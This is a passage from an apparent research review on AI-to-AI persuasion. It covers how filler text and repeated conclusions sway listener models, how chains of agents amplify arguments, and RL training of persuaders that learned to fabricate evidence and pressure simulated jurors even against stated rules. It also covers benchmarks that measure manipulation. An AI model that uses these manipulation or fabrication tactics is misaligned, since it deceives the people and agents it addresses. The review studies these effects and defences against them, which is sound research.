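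The persuaders' knowledge of the correct answers may explain these results. Every persuader on the MMLU questions had to defend a wrong answer, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons first may include contradictory points in its argument. Bozdag and colleagues found that most models persuade better when they agree with the claim they are defending. A stronger model is more likely to identify an assigned answer as wrong, which could offset some of its advantage in writing. A test in which every persuader argues for a falsehood could underestimate how persuasive strong models are when they agree with their claims.

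### Length and repetition

Features of a message that are unrelated to the quality of its reasoning can also make it much more persuasive. In Zhao and colleagues' grid, adding the persuader's thinking text to its message raised persuasion rates on MMLU by an average of 21 points. To find out why, the researchers had one small model, Hunyuan-7B, persuade another, Qwen2.5-7B, and replaced the thinking text with other material. Every replacement except the text taken from Gemini had the same number of tokens (words or pieces of words) as the original.

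| Text sent along with the argument | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Hunyuan's own thinking text | 65.8% |
| Meaningless filler symbols | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated over and over | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking text on the same question | 32.4% |

Filler was almost as persuasive as real reasoning, and repeating the conclusion worked better. Longer filler was also more persuasive. The persuasion rate was 47.0% with 20 tokens of filler, about the same as with none, and rose steadily to 67.8% with 1,000 tokens.

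Repetition seems to matter less than the table suggests. Zhao and colleagues fixed the length of the added text at 362 tokens, the average for Hunyuan's thinking, and varied how many times the conclusion appeared among the filler. The persuasion rate was about 73% whether the conclusion appeared once or ten times. Adding only a 20-token repetition of the conclusion, with no filler, raised the rate from 46.3% to 62.3%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from restating the conclusion once, and extra length adds some.

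The content of the thinking text still had an effect. Gemini is a much stronger model, yet adding its thinking text made Hunyuan's message less persuasive than adding none. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to flawed or contradictory reasoning. Gemini's text may have included doubts about the wrong answer, which Qwen noticed. If so, Qwen could recognise an objection but did not need good reasons to switch answers.

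Zhao and colleagues also measured Qwen's attention, the weight the model gives each token, to different parts of a message. In one example, each token of the conclusion received 0.63% of the attention in the final layer, and each token of the explanation only 0.03%. Hiding the conclusion stopped the persuasion. This result is weaker evidence than the substitution test, since a listener that cannot see which answer the persuader recommends can hardly adopt it.

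The test set has nearly 10,000 questions, so chance cannot explain gaps of 15 or 20 points, but the substitution test involved only one pair of models. Qwen2.5-7B is not a reasoning model, and the prompt told it to reply with a single letter. Because it could not examine the argument before answering, a crude response to length is less surprising than it would be in an agent that can think first. Telling ordinary models to think step by step made them slightly more resistant to persuasion. The correct answer was always option A and the wrong one option D, and swapping them changed the persuasion rates, although the pattern across models remained.

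A length effect complicates comparisons between persuaders, because a model that writes more may seem to argue better. Huang and colleagues limited every message to 75 words, which may be one reason their persuaders differed so little. A weak or malicious agent can also gain influence easily by writing longer messages. As a defence, Zhao and colleagues told persuadees to look for misleading or irrelevant statements in the message before answering, and persuasion rates fell in several models. However, that test used only harmful messages, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the instruction could also make an agent reject useful corrections.

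### Passing an argument on

In a system of several agents, an argument may reach its target through an intermediary. Zhao and colleagues had one model persuade a second, which then wrote its own message to a third in favour of whatever answer it now held. On factual questions, the intermediary often weakened the argument. Qwen3-32B persuaded Hunyuan-7B, with reasoning off, in 54.2% of direct attempts, but in only 19.6% when the weaker Llama 3 8B was the intermediary. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the small model could adopt the conclusion but could not reconstruct the argument for it.

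The persuasion rate was sometimes higher with an intermediary. With Llama 3 8B between two versions of Hunyuan, it was 65.5%, compared with 63.9% for a direct message. Even if both figures rest on all 1,000 claims in the set, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. A more striking case was the chain from a weak persuader, Llama 3 8B, to a strong persuadee, DeepSeek-R1.

| Steps from Llama 3 8B to DeepSeek-R1 | Opinions | Factual questions |
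|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct) | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 23.5% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 31.7% | 8.2% |
| 3, intermediaries in the other order | 22.2% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 21.2% | 5.7% |

On matters of opinion, passing the weak model's argument through two intermediary models almost tripled its success rate against the strong model, DeepSeek-R1. Each intermediary rewrote the argument, so DeepSeek-R1 read a version written by a different model, which may have suited it better. Reversing the order of the intermediaries removed almost half of the gain. Because order matters this much, the success rate of a chain is hard to predict from the success rates of its links, and networks of many agents are even harder to predict.

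### Neutral and committed listeners

Nogueira and colleagues tested whether persuader strength matters more when the listener already leans one way. They first recorded each assistant's position in conversations with a simulated user who explored both sides without taking one. A separate model, Qwen3.5-397B, read each conversation and classified the final reply. In that reply, the assistant took a side in 438 of the 494 combinations of assistant and topic and was neutral in 55.

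Three persuaders, each playing a human user, then argued with the assistants for five turns. They were Opus 4.6, the smaller Haiku 4.5 and Sabiazinho-4, a small model from Maritaca AI, the Brazilian company where most of the researchers work. In the neutral cases, each persuader argued each side once, making 110 conversations. In a random sample of 200 committed cases, each persuader argued against the assistant's position. A few of those conversations produced no usable result.

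| Persuader | Neutral assistants won over | Committed assistants won over |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 92 of 110 (83.6%) | 142 of 200 (71.0%) |
| Haiku 4.5 | 89 of 110 (80.9%) | 118 of 199 (59.3%) |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 85 of 110 (77.3%) | 116 of 198 (58.6%) |

The gap between Opus and Sabiazinho was about 6 points with neutral assistants and 12 with committed ones. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that the quality of the argument starts to matter only when the persuader has to overcome an existing opinion, and that otherwise a weak persuader does nearly as well as a strong one.

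These samples are small enough for chance to play a part. If p₁ and p₂ are two success rates from n₁ and n₂ independent conversations, the standard error of their difference is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the observed difference.

| Comparison between Opus 4.6 and Sabiazinho-4 | Difference | Rough 95% interval |
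|---|---|---|
| Gap with committed assistants | 12 points | 3 to 22 |
| Gap with neutral assistants | 6 points | −4 to 17 |
| How much larger the committed gap is | 6 points | −8 to 20 |

Opus's advantage with committed assistants is thus unlikely to be due to chance alone. Its advantage with neutral assistants could be zero, or as large as with committed assistants. The last row is the most relevant to Nogueira and colleagues' conclusion, and it does not show whether commitment affects the value of a strong persuader.

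The intervals are approximate because the conversations were not independent. All three persuaders faced the same cases, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise than the formula implies. But there were only 13 assistants, and they reacted very differently. Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 yielded to each of the three persuaders in only 6% to 27% of committed cases. The persuader mattered more for assistants that yielded easily. Mistral Large 3 yielded to Opus 94% of the time and to Haiku 61%, and Llama 4 Maverick 100% and 83%. These individual figures are uncertain, since each is based on about 15 conversations, but the assistants differed enough that another set of 13 could well produce a different overall gap.

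The word "committed" also overstates how firmly many of these assistants held a position. When Nogueira and colleagues ran the same conversation twice, the two final verdicts agreed 79% of the time, so an assistant that took a side once might not have done so again. In a sample of debates with neutral users, only 8% of assistants had taken a side after the first turn, and most took one only when pressed at the end. The persuader then began a new conversation, in which the assistant had not yet stated a position. The assistant might have resisted more if it could see its earlier position, since Gemma switched less than half as often when Kumaran and colleagues showed it its own earlier answer.

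The persuaders posed as human users, so their success rates partly reflect some deference to users. The experiment by Atwell and colleagues showed that this deference varies widely between models. It probably raised the success rates of all three persuaders, but it is less likely to explain the gap between them, unless Opus was more convincing in the role of a user. It may even have narrowed the gap, since an assistant that agrees with every user will agree with a weak persuader as often as with a strong one. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would persuade another agent that knew it was talking to an agent.

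### Why the results on persuader strength differ

Zhao and colleagues found little effect of persuader strength, while Nogueira and colleagues found a 12-point gap with committed assistants. One difference is that Zhao's persuaders sent a single message, while Nogueira's had five turns to answer objections. Longer conversations produce more persuasion. In a sample of Nogueira and colleagues' debates, the assistant's reply matched the user's side 41% of the time after the first turn and 78% after the fifth. But extra turns don't necessarily favour strong persuaders. Bozdag and colleagues tested both lengths and found roughly the same ranking of persuaders. In their longer conversations, the first two arguments had the greatest influence for most persuaders.

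The studies' different criteria for success seem to explain their results better than the use of facts in one and opinions in the other, because Zhao and colleagues found little effect of persuader strength on opinions either. In their study, a persuadee that supported or opposed a claim had only to become neutral, and a neutral one had only to take a side. They deliberately left out full reversals from support to opposition. Nogueira and colleagues' committed assistants had to make that full reversal, while their neutral assistants only had to take a side. On comparable tasks the two studies roughly agree, since neither shows a clear advantage for strong persuaders when the persuadee needs to move only one step.

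The factual questions are another reason to expect a small effect, and Zhao and colleagues limit their conclusion to simple questions. If a persuadee firmly knows the answer, no argument may move it, and if it has guessed, almost any argument will persuade it. The persuader's skill makes little difference in either case. Strong persuaders also had the handicap of knowing that the answers they defended were wrong.

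The range of models is a less convincing explanation. Zhao and colleagues' persuaders ranged from models with 7 billion parameters to DeepSeek-R1 with 685 billion, so they varied enough to show a difference. However, they were all released before Opus 4.6. In Nogueira and colleagues' committed cases, Haiku 4.5 and Sabiazinho-4 were less than one point apart, so the whole effect comes from Opus 4.6. Opus may have done better because it is a stronger model, or because of something more specific, such as writing longer messages or being more insistent. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities because it had only three persuaders and did not fix message length.

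## Training agents to persuade and to resist

To test whether a strong persuader succeeds through general ability or a narrower skill, researchers can train one model to persuade or to resist persuasion and test it before and after. Comparisons between models cannot show this, since any two models differ in many ways. If a small model can learn to persuade as well as a much larger one, general test scores do not reliably predict which of two agents will persuade the other.

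### Rewarding a change of mind

Most of this training uses reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. For a persuader, each attempt is a conversation, and the score depends on how much the persuadee's view changes. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations based on records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. The persuader plays a prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence. The persuadee plays a juror and states its probability of conviction after each of three messages. The reward is the final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for using the required format.

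Suppose the persuader tries the same case four times, and the juror starts at 0.1 each time and ends at 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. Leaving out the format bonus, the rewards are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7, which average 0.3. Wei and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each attempt's reward with the group average. Here it would make messages like those in the fourth attempt more likely and messages like those in the other three less likely. The reward does not depend on whether the defendant was guilty or whether the prosecutor's claims were true. If the fourth attempt succeeded because of an invented witness, the persuader becomes more likely to invent witnesses.

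The persuader learns nothing from the comparison when all four attempts in a group earn the same reward. If it is rewarded only for the persuadee's final agreement and succeeds 5% of the time, this happens in 81% of groups. At a success rate of 25%, it happens in 32%. An untrained persuader therefore learns slowly against a very resistant persuadee, which is one reason to start training with easier cases and move to harder ones.

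Another remedy is to reward progress during the conversation, as Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) did in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*. Their persuadee plays a character with a hidden reason for resisting, such as a dislike of pressure. After each reply, the persuadee gets three yes/no questions outside the conversation: whether the persuader understands its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether it feels more open to the proposal. The score for each question is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", and the persuader's reward is half the change in the average score. A turn that moves the average from −0.4 to 0.2 gets a reward of 0.3, even if the conversation ends without a decision.

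This extra reward helped much more at a moderate weight than at a high one. Liu and colleagues ran the training three times, changing only the weight on the extra reward. After 60 steps, the persuader won full agreement in 21.7% of test scenarios with a weight of zero, 52.5% with a weight of 0.5 and 25.0% with a weight of 1. At the highest weight, the persuader made the persuadee more receptive but often failed to get a commitment. Because each weight was tested in only one run, chance may account for part of the gap.

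### How far a small persuader can get

Wei and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, against a 35-billion-parameter juror from the newer Qwen3.5 series. When the juror started at a probability of 0.1, the untrained models raised it to averages of about 0.59 and 0.47. After 100 training steps, both raised it to about 0.96.

If 10% had been an accurate estimate of how often defendants were guilty, a juror that followed Bayes' rule would still have averaged 10% at the end. This juror apparently failed to discount a speaker who argued for conviction in every case. However, the experimenters had assigned the 10%, so the evidence may have justified abandoning it.

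Cheng and You got smaller gains from training in a set-up loosely based on Bayesian persuasion. They trained Llama 3.2 3B to move a persuadee along a seven-point scale of support for a claim, with the change in position as the reward. The table gives the average change, in points, after three rounds. For the trained model, it shows the better result from two training algorithms.

| Persuadee | Untrained 3B persuader | Trained 3B persuader | DeepSeek-R1 |
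|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1.06 |

Training closed only 16% of the 3B model's gap to DeepSeek-R1 when the persuadee was the one used in training, but 70% when it was Mistral 7B, which was not used in training. Mistral was also by far the easiest of the three persuadees to persuade. Even the untrained 3B model persuaded it more than DeepSeek-R1 persuaded Llama. The choice of persuadee mattered more than the training in this experiment. Cheng and You conclude that small trained models remain significantly weaker than the largest ones.

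Liu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter persuader overtook larger models. It won full agreement in 52.5% of conversations, about twice the 25.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of five untrained persuaders. With training on only the outcome and a judge's rating of the conversation, without the reward for progress, the rate was 35.8%. The extra successes came mainly from conversations that would otherwise have ended undecided, since the persuader was rejected outright at least as often as several of the others.

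In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) helped a persuader with 3 billion parameters understand its persuadee. The persuader considers possible objections to its claim, and a separately trained module predicts how far the persuadee agrees with each. They report that the persuader outperformed GPT-4o by 39.4%. This is a relative gain, so the absolute difference could be small if GPT-4o changed its persuadees' views only a little.

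These experiments show that developers can train persuasive skill separately from general ability. Training a model with 3 or 4 billion parameters to argue does not make it better at mathematics, but it can sometimes make the model more persuasive than one that outscores it on almost any general test. However, the larger models in these comparisons had no equivalent training, and they might regain their lead if developers trained them in the same way.

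### Targets outside the training

A persuader may learn only the weaknesses of the model it was trained against, so testing it on other models is essential. This is especially true if developers can train it against a weak model that is cheap to run and then use it on a stronger one.

In *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs*, Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) rewarded a persuader for changing the persuadee's answer, then tested it on models not used in training. Its strategies transferred, succeeding 83% of the time with Qwen-14B and 79% with Llama 3.1 8B, but only 25% with GPT-4o-mini. Training with a curriculum raised the rate for GPT-4o-mini to 38%.

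These success rates are hard to interpret without results from an untrained persuader on the same questions. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, ordinary persuasive messages succeeded more often against both GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B than the trained persuader did. A high success rate against Llama 3.1 8B is therefore weak evidence of skill. Because the questions and procedures differ, the comparison does not show that training made the persuader worse.

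Liu and colleagues included newer targets. Their persuader was trained only against Qwen3-14B, where it won full agreement in 52% of 60 scenarios. On the same scenarios, it succeeded 75% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5. It beat the untrained persuaders shown in the comparison against all three targets. With 60 scenarios per target, each figure has a margin of error of 10 to 13 points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5.

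The transfer may be partly due to the shared instructions. Every persuadee played its character under the same decision procedure, which included, for example, checking whether the persuader had made a concrete request. A persuader that learned to make clear requests would benefit whichever model played the character. The persuadees also had attitudes to defend instead of correct answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the persuader could get Claude Haiku 4.5 to abandon an answer it knew was correct.

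In all the experiments by Wei, Liu, and Cheng and You, the persuadee's parameters stayed fixed while the persuader improved. The results therefore show success only against a few targets that could not adapt. Most of these targets were small or earlier-generation models, and none was among the most capable models available in late 2026.

### Why trained persuaders invent evidence

Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues found that their trained persuaders relied on fabricated citations. Wei and colleagues could measure fabrication more precisely because they could check every claim against the prosecutor's evidence list. Their models invented about one claim per trial before training and more than six after it when facing the juror that started at 0.1. The trained models also pressed the juror more insistently to change its belief. This behavior also appeared in tasks outside the training, in which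 the models persuaded a buyer to view a house or a patient to follow nutrition advice.

Training against harder targets led to more fabrication. The 4-billion-parameter model used false information in 73% of trials after training against a juror that started at 0.5, and in nearly all trials after training against the juror that started at 0.1. Training weak agents against resistant, more capable ones may therefore make the weak agents more dishonest as well as more persuasive.

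Honest methods were also available. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 conversations to see which strategies went with higher final probabilities, after allowing for differences between cases and set-ups. Logical argument was among the strategies most strongly associated with success, but so were false information, misrepresentation and pressure, and the reward did not distinguish honest strategies from dishonest ones. These correlations don't prove that the fabrications caused the jurors to convict.

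To test whether the persuaders recognised their claims as false, Wei and colleagues asked the models whether fabricated claims were true. Trained versions accepted more of these claims than untrained ones. All versions made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked the question on its own. Some of the fabrication therefore came from confusion rather than deliberate deceit. This confusion could help a persuader defend a wrong answer, because a model that no longer recognises a falsehood has less reason to include points that contradict it.

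Wei and colleagues told the persuader which strategies were acceptable and, in some versions, first trained it on examples of honest persuasion. Both measures reduced misconduct at first, but much of the improvement disappeared as training continued. The models' written reasoning identified which strategies were forbidden, but they still used them in their messages.

Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each type of misconduct in a conversation. A juror that starts at 0.1 can move by at most 0.9, so three types of misconduct would cancel the reward for even the largest possible shift. The penalty cut the number of types used per trial by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger, but persuasion improved by only 27% and 26%, compared with roughly 76% and 132% under the original reward. Adding honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini gave the best compromise,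 reducing misconduct by 72% and 61% and improving persuasion by 31% and 49%.

Fabrication and other distortions were harder to reduce than pressure. This may be partly because the penalty is 0.3 whether a persuader invents one claim or six. After being trained to recognise fabrications, the models spotted them almost perfectly, but their own conduct hardly changed.

All these measurements of misconduct are weakened by using the same Qwen3.5 model as the juror, to identify misconduct and to apply the penalties. If the model accepted a false claim as a juror, it might also miss that claim as an auditor, so persuaders trained under the penalty could be less honest than they appear.

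### Learning from examples

Developers can also train a persuader without any conversations, by showing it good arguments. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested this on 835 people. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on conspiracy texts, partly to stop it refusing requests, and then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimisation, which uses pairs of arguments for the same claim and makes the more persuasive one more likely relative to the other.

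Participants rated their agreement with ten political statements before and after reading the model's texts. The average change rose from 0.103 after the conspiracy stage to 0.178 after the imitation stage, a gain of 0.30 standard deviations. The preference stage raised it to 0.185, a further gain of only 0.03 standard deviations. With about 175 people in each group, the 95% interval for this second gain runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24, so the preference stage may still have had a modest benefit. The preference pairs also came from the same collection of arguments as the imitation stage, so the model may have had little left to learn from them.

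Texts by GPT-4 changed opinions no more than neutral texts did. This again suggests that a small trained model can be more persuasive than a larger general one, although GPT-4 did much better in earlier studies by other researchers. People reading a single text may also respond differently from agents in conversation.

### Teaching a persuadee when to yield

Preference pairs can also train the agent being persuaded. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues introduced Persuasion-Balanced Training in 2024 to teach models to accept good arguments as well as reject bad ones. Two models discuss a question with a known answer. At each turn, a program generates several replies and continues the conversation from each, which produces a tree of dialogues. It scores each reply by whether that reply and the turns that follow give the correct answer. It then pairs alternative replies from the same point in the dialogue,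 and training favours the higher-scoring reply in each pair.

Suppose the model has the right answer and its partner argues for a wrong one. If three in four continuations end correctly when the model stands firm, and only one in four when it concedes, training favours standing firm. When the model is wrong and its partner is right, conceding leads to more correct endings, so training favours conceding. The same scoring rule rewards both resistance and concession, unlike training in resistance alone.

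The benefit of balanced training was clearest in teams of unequal models. In untrained pairs, speaking order decided whose answer won, so a pair could perform like its stronger member in one order and like its weaker member in the other. After training, order mattered less, and the stronger model consistently raised the weaker one's performance. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also used dialogues between models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to train one with 70 billion, so a large model can learn when to yield from conversations between much smaller ones.

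Later tests suggest that there is still much room for improvement. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, GPT-4o answered 55.9% of difficult multiple-choice questions correctly on its own. Its score averaged about 60% across equal amounts of misleading and helpful persuasion. A model that accepted every correction and resisted every misleading argument would have scored about 78%. GPT-4o thus achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement over never changing its answer.

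More recent work has focused on resistance. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Belief*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) studied persuasion on factual, medical and social-bias questions in six models, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They also trained models to recognise persuasive tactics while keeping their correct answers. A model could meet that goal by ignoring its partner, so the training needs a separate test of whether the model still accepts corrections.

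Recognising tactics may not be enough against a persuader that has learned to fabricate. Honest and dishonest arguments can both cite sources, and a persuadee that sees only the message often cannot tell whether a source exists. Balanced training has the same limitation unless the agent can also look up the citation or, as in other training methods, check a record of how often its partner has been right.

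## Whether different persuasion tests measure the same thing

In some experiments a small trained persuader beat much larger models, and in the crossed experiments the advantage of a stronger persuader ranged from almost nothing to 12 points. Every study used its own test, so some of these differences may come from the tests. If one test rewards good arguments and another rewards a willingness to lie, they may rank the same models differently even though both scores are called "persuasiveness".

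In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published automated tests on the same fifteen models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Five tests call for rational persuasion, which openly uses arguments and evidence. The other four call for manipulation, which works covertly, for example through deception. GPT-4.1-mini played the persuadee in the seven tests that needed one, and GPT-4o was the judge in the three that needed one. In their original versions, three of the tests had each model persuade a copy of itself. Using the same persuadee throughout makes the persuaders comparable, but most of the results then depend on how GPT-4.1-mini responds.

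### Comparing rankings

The tests score models in different units, such as dollars donated or movement on a five-point scale, so Dementaviciute and colleagues compared only the order in which each test placed the models. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how similar two orders are. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and there are n models with no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

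Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average about 0. Suppose three tests rank four models as follows.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Between tests 1 and 2, every model moves by one place, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. Between tests 1 and 3, A drops from first to last while B, C and D each move up one place and stay in the same order, so Σd² = 12 and ρ = −0.2. One model that does badly on one test, perhaps because it refused to take part, can therefore make two otherwise identical rankings look unrelated.

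Across the eight tests that gave stable results, the average correlation between two tests was 0.25. At that level, two tests put a randomly chosen pair of models in the same order roughly 58% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. Seven different models came first across the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two of them and last on another.

Random variation within the tests does not explain the low average correlation between them. Dementaviciute and colleagues split each test's items in half and checked how closely the scores on the two halves matched. Eight tests had reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.99, and correcting for the remaining noise raised the average correlation only to 0.29. The ninth test, a three-agent debate in which the model defends a wrong answer, had a reliability of 0.74, so they left it out of most analyses. The choice of models is a bigger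 source of uncertainty. The 95% interval that accounts for it runs from 0.00 to 0.50, so a different set of fifteen models might show moderate agreement between tests or none.

Most of the agreement between tests came from models at the lower end of the range. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten models the researchers ran on their own hardware, most of them small, and 0.00 among the five they accessed through developers' servers, which include the strongest. The zero may partly reflect the small sample and the difficulty of ranking models of similar ability. Still, these tests seem better at identifying very weak persuaders than at predicting which of two leading models would be more persuasive.

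Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, found even less agreement. They measured how much six models manipulated others in five tasks, including bargaining, selling a product and sitting on a hiring committee. The average correlation between tasks was 0.055. Each correlation is very imprecise with only six models, but the results show no sign of a general tendency to manipulate across tasks.

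### Which tests follow general ability

Dementaviciute and colleagues measured each model's general ability by averaging its standardised scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) and a test of following instructions (IFEval). The table shows how closely each persuasion ranking matched the ability ranking.

| Test | What the persuader must do | Type | Correlation with general ability |
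|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a social or political claim | Rational | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | Rational | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Rational | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human text more persuasive | Rational | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the persuadee to say a secret word without noticing | Manipulation | 0.58 |
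| Benign Request | Get a reluctant persuadee to agree to a harmless request | Rational | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Con the persuadee into giving money | Manipulation | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a false answer | Manipulation | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer in a three-agent debate | Manipulation | Left out as unreliable |

A random ordering of fifteen models would give a correlation between −0.52 and 0.52 about 95% of the time. The correlations for four of the five rational tests exceed that range, and the fifth, for Benign Request, falls just inside it. Of the three reliable manipulation tests, only MakeMeSay has scores that clearly rise with ability.

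The Subjective Opinion test comes from Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues' *Persuade Me if You Can*, one of the main sources for the view that larger models generally persuade better. The test's ranking of models is closer to the ability ranking than to any other persuasion ranking, so the paper's result may be a poor guide to other kinds of persuasion.

Two tests can also correlate only because scores on both rise with general ability. Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat correlate with ability at 0.90 and 0.63, which alone would produce a correlation between them of about 0.90 × 0.63 = 0.57. The observed correlation was 0.56, and it fell to −0.01 when Dementaviciute and colleagues controlled for ability. The same adjustment raised the correlation between False Claim and Reduce Meat from −0.11 to 0.39. Across all pairs of reliable tests, it lowered the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.15.

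The rational tests correlated with one another at 0.56 on average, while the manipulation tests correlated at only 0.03 with one another and 0.06 with the rational tests. But Dementaviciute and colleagues tried eighteen ways of grouping the tests, and after they corrected for this, chance could easily explain this difference (p = 0.39). It is still unclear what the tests have in common beyond general ability.

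### Ability and willingness

A persuasion score depends on how often a model tries to persuade as well as how well it does when it tries. If refusals count as zero, then

score = share of tasks attempted × success rate when attempting

A model can score 50% by attempting every task and succeeding half the time, or by refusing half the tasks and succeeding at all the others. The second model is much more dangerous to a persuadee if someone finds a way around its refusals.

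Dementaviciute and colleagues counted refusals as zero in their main results, then repeated the analysis without them. The average correlation between tests rose from 0.25 to 0.34. More than half of the increase came from MakeMeSay, where Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game. Nearly all the rest came from MakeMePay, where Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, refused almost every time. With so few models involved, a different selection could make the increase much larger or smaller.

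Models also declined indirectly, by appearing to do the task while arguing for the truth. In False Claim, GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but it corrected the false answer in 64% of its paragraphs. Counting both kinds of refusal, EXAONE 4.0.1 32B, an open model from LG, declined to write 12% of its paragraphs as asked, the lowest share of any model, and Claude Fable 5.1 declined 84%, the highest. Models that declined more often scored lower (ρ = −0.81), and stronger models declined more often.

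When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only the paragraphs that supported the false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded GPT-4.1-mini 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. But only 36% of Sol's paragraphs supported the claim, so if the others never succeeded, its overall score would be about 0.36 × 91% = 33%. A model with the median success rate that declined only 12% of the time would score 55%, even though it was less persuasive when it argued for the claim. Excluding the paragraphs in which models declined raised the False Claim test's average correlation with the other reliable tests from −0.26 to 0.38.

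The 91% may exaggerate GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, because when a model declines most of the time, the paragraphs it does write may be the easiest to make convincing. GPT-4.1-mini, the persuadee in this test, also decided which paragraphs supported the false claim. A cleaner method is to test a model before its final safety training, when it refuses less. Developers can do this, and OpenAI has run MakeMePay and MakeMeSay on models before and after that training.

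Indirect refusals could also help explain why Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models were no better at defending wrong answers. Some of the persuaders may have argued for the right answer without openly refusing the task, or argued only weakly for the wrong one. If so, a strong agent's safety training gives a weak agent some protection, even if the weak agent couldn't resist the strong agent's arguments.

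### Evidence from human listeners

Experiments with people provide a check that does not depend on GPT-4.1-mini. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested messages from 24 models in an experiment with 25,982 American adults. Each tenfold increase in a model's parameters added about 2.9 percentage points to the change in opinion, so going from 10 to 100 billion parameters helped only as much as going from 1 to 10 billion.

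Much of that gain came from basic competence. The smallest models sometimes wrote incoherent text, strayed from the topic or failed to argue for the assigned side. After Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for these failures, model size no longer had a statistically significant effect. This fits the automated tests, in which the smallest models mostly ranked near the bottom but the order of the rest differed from test to test.

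Tests using conversations gave a similar result. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models talk to 76,977 people in Britain. Ten times as much training compute added 1.6 points to the persuasive effect, less than the 3.5-point gap between two releases of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training. Among models whose later training was done by their developers, the researchers found no reliable effect of scale.

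Instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) had four chatbots argue with Americans about immigration and the minimum wage. GPT-5 had the largest estimated effect of the four when told simply to persuade, changing the share of people on its side by 20 points, but the smallest, at 11 points, when told to rely on information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect rose from 17 to 20 points with the same change in instructions. The exact order is uncertain because the margins of error are wide. Refusals don't explain the differences, since only one conversation contained any.

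A persuader's advantage can shrink with repeated contact. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz. Either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human with a financial incentive tried to persuade them, arguing for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Claude's success rate started about 13 points above the human persuaders' rate. It then fell by about one point per question while theirs stayed level, so Claude's lead was about 4 points by the tenth question.

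Claude's persuasiveness declined significantly only when it argued for wrong answers. After Claude had argued against a correct answer and people had stayed at least 80% confident in it, they followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. Liu, Salvi and colleagues, who had not planned this analysis in advance, conclude that people learned to discount Claude's arguments.

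The quantity of argument affects how far people are persuaded, as it did for the small models in the one-to-one experiments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were 4.1 points more persuasive than elite debaters who had received coaching. The lead disappeared when the AI had to write messages of about 55 words at human speed, instead of nearly 300 words almost instantly. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people were poor at telling them apart.

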